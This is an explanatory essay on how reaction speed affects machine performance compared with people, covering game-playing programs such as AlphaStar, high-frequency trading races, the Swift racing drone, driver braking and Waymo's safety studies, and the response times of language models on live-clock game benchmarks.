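Even with the delay, the program received, all at once, a list of everything its team could see, while a person has to move the view around the map to find the same facts. Irpan (2019), who writes a blog about machine learning, thought its play in 2019 looked like that of a person with very good control rather than something impossible. That is one viewer's impression, but such impressions matter to whether people would accept the match as fair.

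### Accuracy and stamina

Accuracy is easy to confuse with reaction speed. In the first Capture the Flag study, the programs hit with 80% of their attempted tags and people with 48%. When the researchers reduced the programs' accuracy to about the human level, again without retraining, the programs' win rate fell but stayed above the human one. At long range people had the advantage, probably because they saw a sharper picture. People made 17% of their tags from beyond five units of map distance, and the programs made 0.5%.

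Oh, Rho and colleagues at the South Korean company NCSOFT trained three programs to play the fighting game Blade & Soul (*Creating Pro-Level AI for a Real-Time Fighting Game Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2019). They delayed the programs by an average of 230 milliseconds to match the reaction time of professional players, and rewarded each program differently to produce three styles of play. The aggressive program lost points as time passed and for keeping its distance, while the defensive one had a stronger incentive to protect its own health. All three then played against professionals, including some in front of an audience at the 2018 world championship.

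| Style | Win rate against a standard program | Record against professionals | Average length of a fight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 59.5% | 11–1 | 67 seconds |
| Balanced | 63.8% | 5–7 | 92 seconds |
| Defensive | 63.2% | 5–5 | 180 seconds |

The aggressive program had the worst record of the three against another program and by far the best against people. All three had the same delay, so reaction time cannot explain the difference. In interviews after the early matches, the researchers learned that human players often need a short rest between exchanges, and the aggressive program never gave them one. A program's throughput stays the same throughout a match, even with an imposed delay.

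The record is limited evidence because there were only 34 games, and the same two players took part in 27 of them. They also chose how many games to play against each style. Oh and colleagues didn't report matches against an undelayed version, so the result shows that a program can win at human speed but not how much the 230-millisecond delay weakened its play.

### The AlphaStar dispute

The argument about fairness became public in January 2019, when DeepMind announced that its program AlphaStar had beaten two professionals at StarCraft II. In this game each player builds an economy and an army, and may have to control hundreds of units at once. AlphaStar won 5–0 against both Dario Wünsch, who plays as TLO, and Grzegorz Komincz, who plays as MaNa. Wünsch was not playing the race, or faction, he normally uses in competition.

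DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) reports an average delay of 350 milliseconds from observation to action, slower than a person's reaction in a laboratory. The program also averaged fewer actions per minute (277) than Komincz (390) or Wünsch (678). DeepMind concluded that the program won through better decisions, not through faster clicking, faster reactions or its view of the map.

A program's average speed over a whole game is a poor guide to its speed in battle. A program could average 277 actions a minute over a ten-minute game, which looks human, while spending 30 seconds in battle at 1,000 a minute and the rest of the game at 239. DeepMind clarified a few days later that Wünsch's figure was high because he used keys that repeat rapidly, and that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than those of either player.

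The other complaint was that AlphaStar could observe all the visible units on the map directly, as if it had zoomed out, while its opponents had to move a camera from place to place. After the ten games, DeepMind trained a version that had to use a camera, and Komincz beat it in a live match. Rock Paper Shotgun's *Google DeepMind AI beats StarCraft 2 pros 10-1* noted that the program lost as soon as DeepMind removed one of its superhuman advantages. On a StarCraft forum, a reader of *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* (2019) suggested that the fair score was 10–0 for the version with the full view and 0–1 for the one with the camera.

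One game is weak evidence, and the camera version had trained for only seven days. DeepMind's internal ratings put it almost level with the other version, but those ratings came from games against other programs and may not reflect an advantage against people, as happened with the aggressive Blade & Soul program. Komincz said after his defeat that he had realised how much his play depended on forcing mistakes and exploiting human reactions. Some of his skill therefore lay in beating slow opponents, and it helped him less against a program that did not make their mistakes.

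In October, DeepMind (2019) presented a new version that used a camera and had stricter limits on its actions. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues report in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that the program could make at most 22 distinct actions in any five seconds, or 264 a minute. This limit prevented long bursts, but the program could still use all 22 actions within a single second.

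The program took about 110 milliseconds to turn an observation into an action, and it also decided in advance when to look again, on average 370 milliseconds later. An unexpected event would therefore go unseen for an average of at least 185 milliseconds, half that interval, which makes the typical reaction time about 300 milliseconds or more. The 110-millisecond delay occurred only in live games, so the program had to cope with a delay it had not trained with.

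This version played anonymously on the official online ladder and reached a rating above 99.8% of active European players. Its best rating, 6,275 with the Protoss race, was close to Wünsch's rating of roughly 6,335. In January DeepMind had estimated that its programs were above 7,000. That estimate and the ladder rating come from different methods, and the later program had to play all three races on several maps, so the gap can't be attributed to the limits alone. Still, the unrestricted program had seemed far better than professionals, while the restricted one was about as good as a professional.

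Wünsch wrote that the new conditions felt "very fair" and that AlphaStar no longer caught everything when he attacked in several places at once. His judgement carries some weight because he had lost to the earlier version, but he was not independent, since he advised DeepMind and is an author of the paper. Vinyals and colleagues admit that there is no accepted definition of fairness for such matches. Even with a similar number of actions, a computer can switch between completely different actions from one step to the next with a precision that people cannot match.

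Researchers retrained AlphaStar with different action limits. Lower limits made it significantly weaker, as expected, but higher limits also made it weaker. The researchers suspect that a program with more actions uses its training to perfect small battles and learns fewer strategies. Wünsch told Rock Paper Shotgun's *We spoke to Google about their AI* that before the restrictions, play was "a little bit degenerate", and one perfectly executed attack with one type of unit was often enough to win. Soon after the restrictions, he saw a wider range of strategies.

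This makes it hard to hold skill fixed while changing speed. A program that can act quickly while learning from scratch may never learn what it would need if it had to act slowly, so two programs that differ only in speed at the start of training can end up with different skills. The argument for faster input and output assumes an agent that already has its skills and can always choose to act more slowly. AlphaStar's limits applied while it was still learning, and allowing it more actions over a fixed amount of training made it play worse. Giving a fully trained program more actions would be a different experiment. For a version of AlphaStar that had only imitated human games, even the October limit made no difference to its results, presumably because it had learned to play at a human pace.

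## Trading, drone racing and driving

A researcher can add a 200-millisecond delay to a game-playing program and count how many more matches it loses. Such tests are rarely possible with traders' real money or with cars on public roads, so latency's effect there has to be inferred from indirect evidence. A machine may beat a person because it reacts sooner, but also because it never looks away, has sensors that measure things people cannot see, or makes better decisions. In one kind of trading, nearly all of the advantage comes from low latency. In drone racing, low latency is one advantage among several, and in driving it probably matters less than constant attention.

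### Races to an out-of-date price

An exchange keeps a list of offers to buy and sell each share. Many are from firms that both buy and sell, for example buying at £10.00 and selling at £10.01, and earn the penny difference. If news raises the share's value to £10.05, a firm selling at £10.01 races to cancel its offer while everyone else who has seen the news races to buy at that price.

Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, call this latency arbitrage, a profit so mechanical and obvious that capturing it depends mainly on speed. Their simplest example is a share that trades on several exchanges. When its price changes on one, traders race to trade on the others at the old price.

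The economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim (2015) studied two investments whose prices should move together. One is a futures contract on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, which trades in Chicago. The other is a fund that tracks the same index and trades near New York. According to the Richmond Fed's summary of their work, the typical opportunity to profit from a gap between their prices lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011. Even the 2005 window was less than half as long as a simple human reaction, so a person watching both prices could not have used it.

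The profit from each opportunity stayed the same while the time available to take it shrank. The size of the price gap depends on how far the Chicago price jumps, so faster traders in New York change only who collects the profit and how soon.

Speed therefore pays only while rivals are slower. Suppose two firms compete for a £2 prize 500 times a day. At equal speed, each wins half the races and makes £500. If one spends £100 a day on a faster link and wins every race, it makes £900 and its rival makes nothing. If the rival then buys the same link, each firm again wins half the races but makes only £400. Neither gains by giving up the link, because it would then lose every race.

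*Risk and return in high-frequency trading*, by Baron, Brogaard and colleagues, found that differences in relative latency accounted for large differences in trading performance among real firms. Some firms moved up the speed ranking by upgrading their colocation (keeping their computers in the same building as the exchange's), and their trading performance improved. This is about as close as trading comes to the games researchers' experiment, since the same firm became faster. The evidence is still weaker, because a firm that pays for better colocation may also be improving its programs.

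### How small the margins are

Ordinary market data leave out failed attempts to buy or cancel, so they don't show which traders arrived too late. Aquilina and colleagues obtained every message between traders and the London Stock Exchange for nine weeks in autumn 2015, including the failed attempts, so they could see who lost each race as well as who won.

The shares of each of the 100 largest companies averaged 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The most common winning margin was 5 to 10 microseconds, at least 20,000 times shorter than a simple human reaction. Small random delays inside the exchange's computers matter at this scale, and in about 4% of races the winner's message had arrived slightly after the first loser's. An average race was worth only about £2, but races made up about 22% of trading volume in these shares.

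People are too slow for such races, and so are most of the more capable programs. In an essay published by Berfrois, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie writes that the signals behind these trades are often surprisingly simple and commonly known among high-frequency trading firms. A program needs little judgement to recognise one. A large language model needs about 100 microseconds for each matrix multiplication, so a typical race would be over before it finished the first. A cleverer program would lose if it took even 100 microseconds longer to reach the same conclusion.

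Firms have worked hard to remove the remaining delay. Global Trading's *The need for speed* describes chips with circuits configured for one job, which start sending an order before the whole message from the market has arrived. PERC's *Trading at the Speed of Light*, a review of MacKenzie's book of that name, mentions a firm that could reportedly respond in 42 nanoseconds, the time light takes to travel about 13 metres. The figure is hearsay that one of MacKenzie's interviewees had heard about another firm.

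Unlike people, these programs can also pay constant attention. At 537 races a day in each of 100 shares, more than 100 races start every minute, and no person could follow them all. But every serious competitor's program watches all the time, so constant attention gives no firm an advantage over the others. The top six firms won 82% of the races in Aquilina and colleagues' data, and they also lost 87%, because they entered so many.

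In about 20% of races, the winner had lost money one second later, because the price moved back or the signal was misleading. Better judgement could presumably avoid some of these losses, but only if it took almost no time.

Slower firms can still trade. In a theoretical model of these markets by Aquilina and colleagues, a slow firm that posts prices loses every race but can break even, because the gap between its buying and selling prices covers the losses. In their data, firms outside the top six had posted about 58% of the offers that racers took. Investors bear the cost through slightly worse prices. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that removing latency arbitrage would cut the market's cost of trading by 17%, and that about $5 billion a year is at stake in the world's stock markets.

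They think a small change in the rules could end the race. In a frequent batch auction, the exchange collects orders for a short interval and then processes them together. Suppose the interval is 100 milliseconds and one firm is 10 microseconds faster than another. The lead would matter only if the news arrived in the last 10 microseconds of the interval, about once in 10,000 times. Otherwise, whoever offered the best price would win. Speed is valuable here largely because exchanges choose to handle orders one by one as they arrive.

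### Price spikes too short for people

Trading programs also raise the question of whether people can step in when something goes wrong. Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2012), in *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, searched American share prices from 2006 to 2011 for sudden crashes and spikes. They counted an event if the price moved in the same direction at least ten times in a row and changed by more than 0.8% within 1.5 seconds. They found 18,520 such events, more than ten for every trading day. One crash and one spike they used as examples each lasted 25 milliseconds.

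The longer events followed a power law, a pattern in which large changes are rarer than small ones by a predictable amount. The pattern broke down when Johnson and colleagues included crashes shorter than about 650 milliseconds or spikes shorter than about 950. They note that a chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds just to realise that her king is in checkmate. They conclude that people and programs set prices together over longer periods, but that over shorter ones only programs act, and they often crowd into the same strategy.

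Nobody can intervene in a 25-millisecond crash, but it is much less certain that fast reactions cause such crashes. *Impact and Recovery Process of Mini Flash Crashes* reports that in at least 60% of the events it covers, a single order made up the largest part of the price change. Suppose buyers are offering to take 100 shares at each of £10.00, £9.95 and £9.90. A single order to sell 300 shares at whatever price is available immediately pushes the price down by 1%. An ordinary investor could place that order with a mouse click, and no program needs to react to anything.

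Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, reached a similar conclusion from 100 heavily traded American shares in each of 2014 and 2021. The largest jumps tended to come after small amounts of trading, and the gap between buying and selling prices widened before the events began, which suggests there were few offers to trade at the time. Most events happened just after the main session opened or closed, when offers are often scarce. Henrichs and colleagues think that traders cancelled their offers, leaving gaps between the remaining prices, and that an order then moved the price across one of those gaps. If so, it doesn't matter whether a person or a program placed the order, though they do not rule out other causes.

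They counted 526 events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. Faster trading did not necessarily cause the rise, because 444 of the 2021 events happened in American Airlines shares on 28 January, during a short squeeze, when traders who have bet against a share rush to buy it back.

### Swift against three drone-racing champions

A trading program can win by reacting first because its response is already decided. A racing drone also has to work out where it is and plan a path through gates, at speeds that can exceed 100 kilometres an hour. Human pilots sit on the ground and wear headsets that show video from the drone's camera.

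Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, built an autonomous drone called Swift that raced with only the sensors and computer it carried. A neural network found the corners of the gates in the camera image. Swift combined these with readings from an inertial sensor, which measures acceleration and rotation, to estimate its position and speed. A second, small network turned the estimate into commands for thrust and rotation, the same kind that human pilots give.

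Swift learned to fly in a simulator by reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for progress towards the next gate and for keeping that gate in view. The simulator did not at first reproduce the errors of real flight, so the researchers flew the drone on the real track, used external cameras to measure how its estimates and movements differed from the simulation, and added those differences to the simulator for further training.

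The races took place in June 2022 in a hangar at Dübendorf Airport near Zurich, according to the University of Zurich's *Drone race*. The track had seven gates and a 75-metre lap, and the first drone to finish three laps won. The human pilots had a week to practise and flew drones of the same weight, shape and power.

| Opponent | Title | Races | Swift's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Vanover | 2019 Drone Racing League world champion | 9 | 5 |
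| Thomas Bitmatta | Two-time MultiGP International Open World Cup champion | 7 | 4 |
| Marvin Schaepper | Three-time Swiss national champion | 9 | 6 |

Swift won 15 of the 25 races. If Swift and its opponents were equally good, it would win at least 15 about 21% of the time, so the races alone are weak evidence that it was better. The lap times are stronger evidence. Over hundreds of laps, Swift was faster on average and more consistent than the champions, and its best race was half a second faster than the best human one.

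### How much of Swift's lead was latency

Swift took 40 milliseconds to turn sensor readings into action, compared with an average of 220 for expert pilots. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone flies 1.1 metres in 40 milliseconds and 6.1 metres in 220. But because the gates do not move, a pilot who has practised for a week can begin each turn early. As with the game-playing programs that predicted the near future, a delay matters most when something unexpected happens.

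The start is the clearest example of the reaction-time advantage, because nobody knows exactly when the signal will sound. Swift left the podium 120 milliseconds before the human pilots on average, about a quarter of the half-second by which its best race beat the best human one. Reacting faster therefore explains some of the lead, but the rest came later. Swift also accelerated harder and reached the first gate at a higher speed.

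Swift gained more time in tight turns. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that it plans further ahead because its training rewarded progress over the whole track, whereas human pilots plan only about one gate ahead. In the hardest manoeuvre, a downward half-loop through two gates, the human pilots were faster at the beginning and the end but slower overall. Swift's advantage here looks like better judgement about the route. Lower latency may also have helped, since a drone that corrects its errors sooner can safely fly closer to its limits. The races do not show how much each contributed.

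Swift's inertial sensor measured forces that the human pilots, sitting on the ground, could not feel. This may be because of why it could turn without seeing the next gate, which the pilots were used to keeping in view. But its camera took only 30 pictures a second and theirs took 120, so Swift got a new picture every 33 milliseconds instead of every 8.

Swift had no way to take its opponent into account. It always flew for the fastest expected time, even when it was far ahead and could have slowed down to avoid a crash, as the human champions did. Four of its ten defeats came from colliding with the other drone, four from hitting a gate, and only two from being slower than the human pilot. Learning when to be careful would probably have won Swift more races than cutting its latency from 40 milliseconds to 20.

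The champions were also much more adaptable. They could crash at full speed and carry on if the drone still worked, while Swift had never learned to recover from a crash. Swift also needed the track to look as it had during training. Guido de Croon, who works on small flying robots at Delft University of Technology, wrote a commentary on the result for *Nature*. According to the summary in Scimex's *Swift AI system can beat professional human drone pilots*, a system that could win anywhere would have to cope with wind, changing light, less clearly marked gates and other drones.

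In April 2025 a drone from de Croon's university, using a single forward-facing camera, beat human champions in a knockout race in Abu Dhabi. That makes it less likely that Swift's success depended on one familiar track, although this race was also on a prepared course.

### Braking distance

A drone race lasts a minute or two, and the pilot is concentrating throughout. A driver may go for years without needing an emergency stop and then need one while thinking about dinner. A car travelling at speed v covers a distance

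v × t + v² / (2a)

before it stops, where t is the delay before braking begins and a is how hard the car brakes. At 50 kilometres an hour the car moves 13.9 metres every second. If braking reduces its speed by 7 metres a second every second, which is reasonable on a dry road, the braking itself takes 13.8 metres. The table shows what happens if a child steps out 20 metres ahead.

| Delay before braking | Distance before braking | Total distance to stop | Speed on reaching the child |
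|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 seconds | 2.8 m | 16.6 m | the car has stopped |
| 0.7 seconds | 9.7 m | 23.5 m | 25 km/h |
| 1 second | 13.9 m | 27.7 m | 37 km/h |
| 1.5 seconds | 20.8 m | 34.6 m | 50 km/h |

A driver who braked within 0.2 seconds, as fast as a laboratory reaction, would not injure the child, but no driver brakes that soon. In a review published in 2000, the psychologist Marc Green estimated that drivers take about 0.7 seconds to brake when they expect to, about 1.25 seconds for an ordinary but unexpected signal, such as the brake lights of the car in front, and about 1.5 seconds for a real surprise, such as something moving into their path.

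The extra time has several causes. The driver's foot has to move from one pedal to the other, while a finger resting on a button is already in place. The driver also has to choose between braking, steering and doing nothing. Children rarely step out, and Hyman's extension of Hick's law predicts slower responses to rare events. The driver may also be looking at a mirror or a phone when the child appears.

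Many dangers on the road also have no clear beginning. Suppose a car 50 metres ahead is travelling 10 kilometres an hour more slowly than yours, and its brake lights are off. Its image on your retina grows as you approach, but people notice this growth only when it exceeds about 0.003 radians, or a sixth of a degree, per second. For a car 1.8 metres wide, that happens at a distance of about 41 metres, more than three seconds later. A radar measures the difference in speed directly, so it does not have to wait. If you timed both from the moment the gap began to close, the radar would seem to react three seconds sooner, but most of that advantage is in sensing.

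Good judgement can compensate for a slow reaction. A driver who notices children playing by the road and slows to 30 kilometres an hour needs 5 metres to brake. Even with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, the car stops in 17.5 metres. A machine that reacted in 0.2 seconds but stayed at 50 kilometres an hour would stop in about the same distance.

### Waymo's model of an attentive driver

Waymo, which runs taxis without human drivers in several American cities, needed a fair standard for how soon its cars should respond to danger. Its researchers modelled a sober driver who is always watching the road, and called the model NIEON, for "non-impaired, eyes always on the conflict". The model's reaction time varies. It is counted from when the situation begins to contradict what an attentive driver would expect, and it is longer if the evidence builds up slowly, as it does when a driver approaches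 a slower car. The researchers based the timing on drivers' behaviour in real crashes and near-crashes.

Waymo puts the model into simulations of dangerous situations and compares the outcomes with those of its own software. In 2022 the company reported results for reconstructed fatal crashes from around Chandler, Arizona. The modelled driver avoided 62.5% of the crashes and the Waymo software avoided 75%. Waymo also estimated that the modelled driver would have reduced the risk of serious injury by 84% and the software by 93%.

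These results roughly separate the effect of attention from the software's other advantages. The real drivers avoided none of the crashes, since the sample contains only crashes that happened. In simulation, replacing them with a sober, attentive person who reacts at human speed prevented 62.5% of the crashes, and replacing that person with the software raised the share to 75%. The additional 12.5 percentage points combine the effects of faster reactions, better sensors and better choices. The split probably exaggerates the value of attention, because the sample leaves out similar situations in which an attentive driver avoided the crash. Waymo also designed both the model of the attentive driver and the software, and ran the simulations itself.

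An earlier Waymo study of fatal crashes in the same area simulated the software in place of the driver who had caused each crash, and the simulated car avoided all of them. This has little to do with reaction time, because a car that keeps to the speed limit and stops at red lights does not create those situations.

Waymo's record on real roads is consistent with its simulations, but is weaker evidence about the cause. In a 2025 study of 56.7 million miles without a human driver, its researchers estimated that Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, and 85% fewer that caused serious injury or death, than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. The human figures came from police records, which the researchers adjusted for unreported crashes. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, had earlier compared insurance claims over 25.3 million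 miles and found 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers.

The human drivers in both comparisons include people who were drunk, asleep or texting, so a car with ordinary human reflexes and perfect attention would also have done much better. The 56.7 million miles are too few to compare deaths. American drivers have roughly one fatal accident per 80 or 90 million miles, so even an average human driver would probably have had none.

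## How quickly today's AI models respond

The racing drone Swift took only 40 milliseconds to turn sensor readings into a command because it used a small network trained for one job. A large language model can hold a conversation, write software and play a game it has never seen, but it usually takes much longer to act. *The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol on live video games and found that it took about 19 seconds per decision. The argument for fast software depends on a mind being both capable and quick, but today's most capable models are often slow.

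### Where a language model's delay comes from

A language model's response time has two parts:

response time = time to first token + (hidden tokens + visible tokens) / rate

The time to the first token includes the trip across the network, any queue at the data centre, and the processing of the user's text, which the model can do mostly in parallel. After that, the model writes one token at a time. Reasoning models also write out their working before they answer, often thousands of tokens of it. The user usually sees little or none of this working, but hidden tokens take as long to produce as visible ones.

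A model that writes 100 tokens a second takes 5 seconds to write a 500-token answer, as long as 25 simple human reactions. An average typist, at 52 words per minute, would need a little over 7 minutes to type the same answer, which is about 375 words. The model has much higher latency than a person but about 87 times the throughput.

The table adds half a second for the first token, and shows how much the hidden reasoning matters.

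| Reply | Hidden tokens | Visible tokens | Time to finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| A one-word move in a game | 0 | 5 | 0.55 seconds |
| A 375-word answer | 0 | 500 | 5.5 seconds |
| A one-word move, after reasoning | 2,000 | 5 | 20.6 seconds |
| A 375-word answer, after reasoning | 2,000 | 500 | 25.5 seconds |

Someone reading the second reply on a screen barely notices the 5.5 seconds, because the words appear as the model writes them, about 19 times faster than people read. A program that needs the complete answer before it can act has to wait for all of it. When the model reasons before replying, both the reader and the program have to wait. A typist who already knew what to say would finish before the reasoning model if the reply was shorter than about 18 words.

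In *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested whether time grows in proportion to tokens. They recorded how long DeepSeek's models took to play whole games on the Chinese company's own service. The total time was 0.0473 seconds per token, or about 21 tokens a second, plus a constant 335 seconds, and this straight line fitted the data almost perfectly. The number of tokens a model writes therefore predicts its delay well, at least on one company's servers.

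### Current speeds and the price of more

Build Fast with AI, a company blog, put the standard output speed of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 at about 61 tokens a second in 2026. At that approximate speed, the model would write about 11 times as fast as a person reads silently and over 50 times as fast as an average typist types.

Response times vary much more than that rate suggests. In the tests by Pan and colleagues, GPT-6.1 Sol's median response took between 5 and 31 seconds, depending on the game. Two language models marketed for speed were faster. The medians were about 3 to 5 seconds for DeepSeek v4.1 Flash with its reasoning switched off, and 0.5 to 0.9 seconds for Xiaomi's MiMo v2.6 Ultra Speed. But one in 20 of MiMo's responses in the Mario game took more than 13 seconds. An attentive person hardly ever reacts 15 times more slowly than usual, so a model's typical response time can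 make it look more dependable than it is.

AI companies began selling speed as a separate product in 2026. Anthropic launched a fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 in February. Willison (2026) noted in *Claude* that it cost six times the normal price, at $30 instead of $5 per million input tokens and $150 instead of $25 per million output tokens. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed* reports that Anthropic recommended fast mode for urgent work such as live debugging, and standard mode for long, unsupervised jobs.

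The premium may have fallen since. By autumn Anthropic was charging $8 and $40 for fast mode on one of its Opus models. If that model's standard price is still $5 and $25, as it was for Opus 4.8 in May, fast mode costs 1.6 times as much as standard, down from six times.

According to Anthropic's *Fast mode*, the service runs the same model with the same abilities but produces up to 2.5 times as many tokens a second. The page does not explain how. One common way is to have each chip serve fewer people at once, so each person's tokens arrive sooner but the chip produces fewer in total. That would explain fast mode's higher price.

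Anthropic notes that the gain is in the output rate, not the time to the first token. If the first token takes half a second, the earlier 500-token answer takes 8.7 seconds at 61 tokens a second and 3.8 seconds at 2.5 times that rate, so the whole reply arrives 2.3 times as fast. A one-word move with no reasoning would take 0.53 seconds instead of 0.58. Paying for a fast mode therefore helps most when a model writes or reasons at length, and does almost nothing for a quick reaction.

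Competitors made similar offers. Journal du Net's *IA : OpenAI, Google et Anthropic déplacent la bataille sur la vitesse* (2026) lists a January agreement between OpenAI and the chip company Cerebras for 750 megawatts of very low-latency computing, and a fast mode in March that ran OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at 1.5 times its usual speed. In May, Google advertised Gemini 3.5 Flash as four times as fast as other frontier models in its class. These speed figures come from the companies selling the models, and some are maximums.

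### The same games with the clock paused and running

Most tests of AI agents use a paused clock, so the environment waits while the model decides. With a live clock, the environment keeps moving. Pan and colleagues built RealtimeBench to run the same tasks both ways. It has 180 tasks, 30 in each of six games: Mario, Snake, Tetris, Temple (a running game), River (a flying and shooting game) and Bird (a game of flapping through gaps between pipes).

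Software gives the model a text description of the game's state and a list of legal moves, and the model picks one without seeing the screen. Until the choice arrives, the game continues with the last command. Pan and colleagues distinguish response latency, the wait for the model's answer, from what they call action age, the time between the observation and when the action takes effect. Action age can be longer because some games accept commands only at fixed moments.

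In one example from the game Snake, the snake moves one square every 667 milliseconds. A model chose to turn left, which was safe at the time, but took 824 milliseconds to answer. By then the snake had moved down a square, where turning left led to a deadly piece of decoy food.

The main comparison is between GPT-6.1 Sol and Jev, a decision model that scores each option on a fixed list instead of writing out an answer. This removes most of the time spent writing tokens. Jev averaged 0.52 seconds per response, and GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 18.97 seconds. Each model played ten test tasks per game, scored from 0 to 100.

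| Game | GPT-6.1 Sol, paused | GPT-6.1 Sol, live | Jev, paused | Jev, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mario | 48.20 | 6.20 | 29.31 | 21.78 |
| Snake | 42.71 | 0.12 | 39.65 | 14.98 |
| Tetris | 57.08 | 0.00 | 26.65 | 17.73 |
| Temple | 43.91 | 0.63 | 25.70 | 10.86 |
| River | 38.00 | 0.10 | 41.59 | 8.63 |
| Bird | 33.20 | 2.00 | 6.93 | 7.07 |
| Average | 43.9 | 1.51 | 28.3 | 13.51 |

When the games paused for each decision, GPT-6.1 Sol beat Jev in five of the six. When they ran in real time, it lost all six and barely acted. Its median response in Tetris took 31 seconds. At the slowest setting, a piece drops one row every 450 milliseconds and crosses a standard 20-row board in 9 seconds, so about three pieces would land before each decision. Its score in Snake amounts to one piece of food in ten games.

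Jev's score also fell by about half under the live clock, even though it answered in half a second. Running the games at twice the normal speed halved its average again, to about 6.6. Bird was the exception. In that game the model picks a schedule of flaps in advance, and the schedule keeps running between responses, which Pan and colleagues suggest may make delays less harmful.

Speed alone was not enough either. None of the 13 models tested without being adapted to the games averaged more than 16.62 on the live clock.

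| Model | Type | Average response | Average live score |
|---|---|---|---|
| StartLux 27B | decision | 0.82 seconds | 16.62 |
| Clef 27B | decision | 0.65 seconds | 16.34 |
| Jev | decision | 0.52 seconds | 13.51 |
| JevK5 4B | decision | 0.25 seconds | 7.42 |
| MiMo v2.6 Ultra Speed | language | 1.60 seconds | 5.95 |
| DeepSeek v4.1 Flash | language | 7.72 seconds | 2.44 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | language | 18.97 seconds | 1.51 |

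JevK5 4B was the quickest of the 13 models, with a response time close to a person's simple reaction time, but it scored less than half as much as the leader. The two best models each had 27 billion parameters (the numbers set during training), compared with JevK5's 4 billion. Among models that answer within a second, better quality was worth a few hundred milliseconds of extra delay.

RealtimeBench scores rank the models against each other but do not show whether any of them is faster or better than a person, because Pan and colleagues did not report human results. A score of 100 means reaching a fixed target, such as 85 pieces of food in Snake or 25 pipes in Bird. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) did test people in *Orak*, a set of 12 games. Three novices all got full marks on Super Mario, while the best of 15 language models got 38%, even though the game paused for it. Those models date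 from 2025 or earlier, and only one of the games is comparable.

The comparison may also be unfair to GPT-6.1 Sol, which ran only at a medium reasoning setting. With less reasoning it would have answered sooner and might have scored higher on the live clock. Unlike the delayed Melee programs, it had not practised with a delay.

### A slow teacher and a fast student

Pan and colleagues used GPT-6.1 Sol's better judgement without making the game wait for it. In their method, TORSI, GPT-6.1 Sol acts as a teacher and Jev as a student:

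1. Jev plays ten practice tasks on the live clock, while software records what it saw, what it chose and how late each action was.
2. GPT-6.1 Sol studies the failures, then tries other moves from saved positions with the game paused or slowed down.
3. It writes draft instructions. Jev tries them at its normal live speed, and GPT-6.1 Sol revises them.
4. Jev plays ten new tasks with the final instructions, and keeps them only if its average score rises.

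Jev plays alone during a real game. One lesson for Mario was to release the jump button after landing before trying to jump again. Another, for Snake, was to keep an escape route instead of chasing food into a dead end. Following these lessons takes much less time than working them out.

Two rounds of teaching raised Jev's average from 13.51 to 24.19, with gains in all six games. Practice seems to have been essential. When GPT-6.1 Sol wrote instructions only from records of Jev's failures, one round left the average at 13.08, slightly below where it started. When teacher and student both practiced, one round raised it to 19.35, though the versions compared did not all get the same amount of practice. The whole process cost about $24.

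The same instructions also helped three other models. StartLux 4B rose from 12.22 to 25.05, although four-fifths of that gain came from Temple. The larger StartLux 27B improved overall but got worse at Tetris and Temple.

Teaching made up for much of the delay, but the taught Jev still scored less on the live clock than the untaught Jev did with the game paused, which was about 28. The method also needs a world that the teacher can save, pause and replay, so it suits games and simulations but not real patients or motorway traffic.

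### Planning and acting at the same time

Wen and colleagues combined a slow model and a fast one during play. Their Real-Time Reasoning Gym has three games: Snake, Freeway (crossing lanes of traffic) and Overcooked (cooking with a partner who acts independently). The game moves one step each time the agent uses up a fixed number of tokens, so the results do not depend on server speed. *Realtime-Bench* (2026), a separate test with almost the same name as Pan and colleagues' benchmark, also counts time in tokens for this reason.

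The study compared three agents. The reactive agent used a model without long reasoning and answered at every step. The planning agent used a reasoning model that thought with no time limit and then carried out several moves in a row. The third, AgileThinker, ran both models at once. Its planner thought continuously, while its fast model started near the end of each step, read the latest game state and whatever the planner had written so far, and chose a move.

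Scores ran from 0 to 1. As the games got harder, the reactive agent fell from 0.89 to 0.15 and AgileThinker from 0.88 to 0.50. As the allowance shrank from 32,000 tokens a step to 4,000, the planning agent fell from 0.92 to 0.05 and AgileThinker from 0.90 to 0.58. With plenty of time, the planning agent was best by a small margin. In one Snake game, the reactive agent went for the nearest apple and trapped itself three moves later. The planning agent worked out the danger but followed a plan based on an old position and hit a wall. AgileThinker used the planner's unfinished warning and headed for a safer apple.

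Wen and colleagues got the best results when they gave the fast model about as many tokens in each step as it would naturally use, around 5,000 in Freeway and 2,000 in the other two games. With far fewer, it had no time to use the plan, and with far more, it had to start too early to receive the planner's latest work.

The time pressure in this experiment was very gentle. At the measured 0.0473 seconds a token, the tightest setting allowed about 3 minutes per move and the loosest about 25. When Wen and colleagues also ran the games on a real clock, at 6 minutes a move, AgileThinker scored 0.88, 0.45 and 0.89 in the three games, while the planning agent scored 0.12, 0.04 and 0.00. A model that cannot choose a direction in Snake within 6 minutes is slower than human players, even if its eventual plan is good.

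Pan and colleagues cite a related method for robots by Black, Galliker and Levine (2025), in which the robot computes its next movements while carrying out the current ones. Suppose a controller plans 50 small movements at a time, enough for one second, and needs 200 milliseconds to plan the next batch. If it starts planning when ten movements remain, the arm never has to stop. The new batch has to continue smoothly from those ten, which are already fixed.

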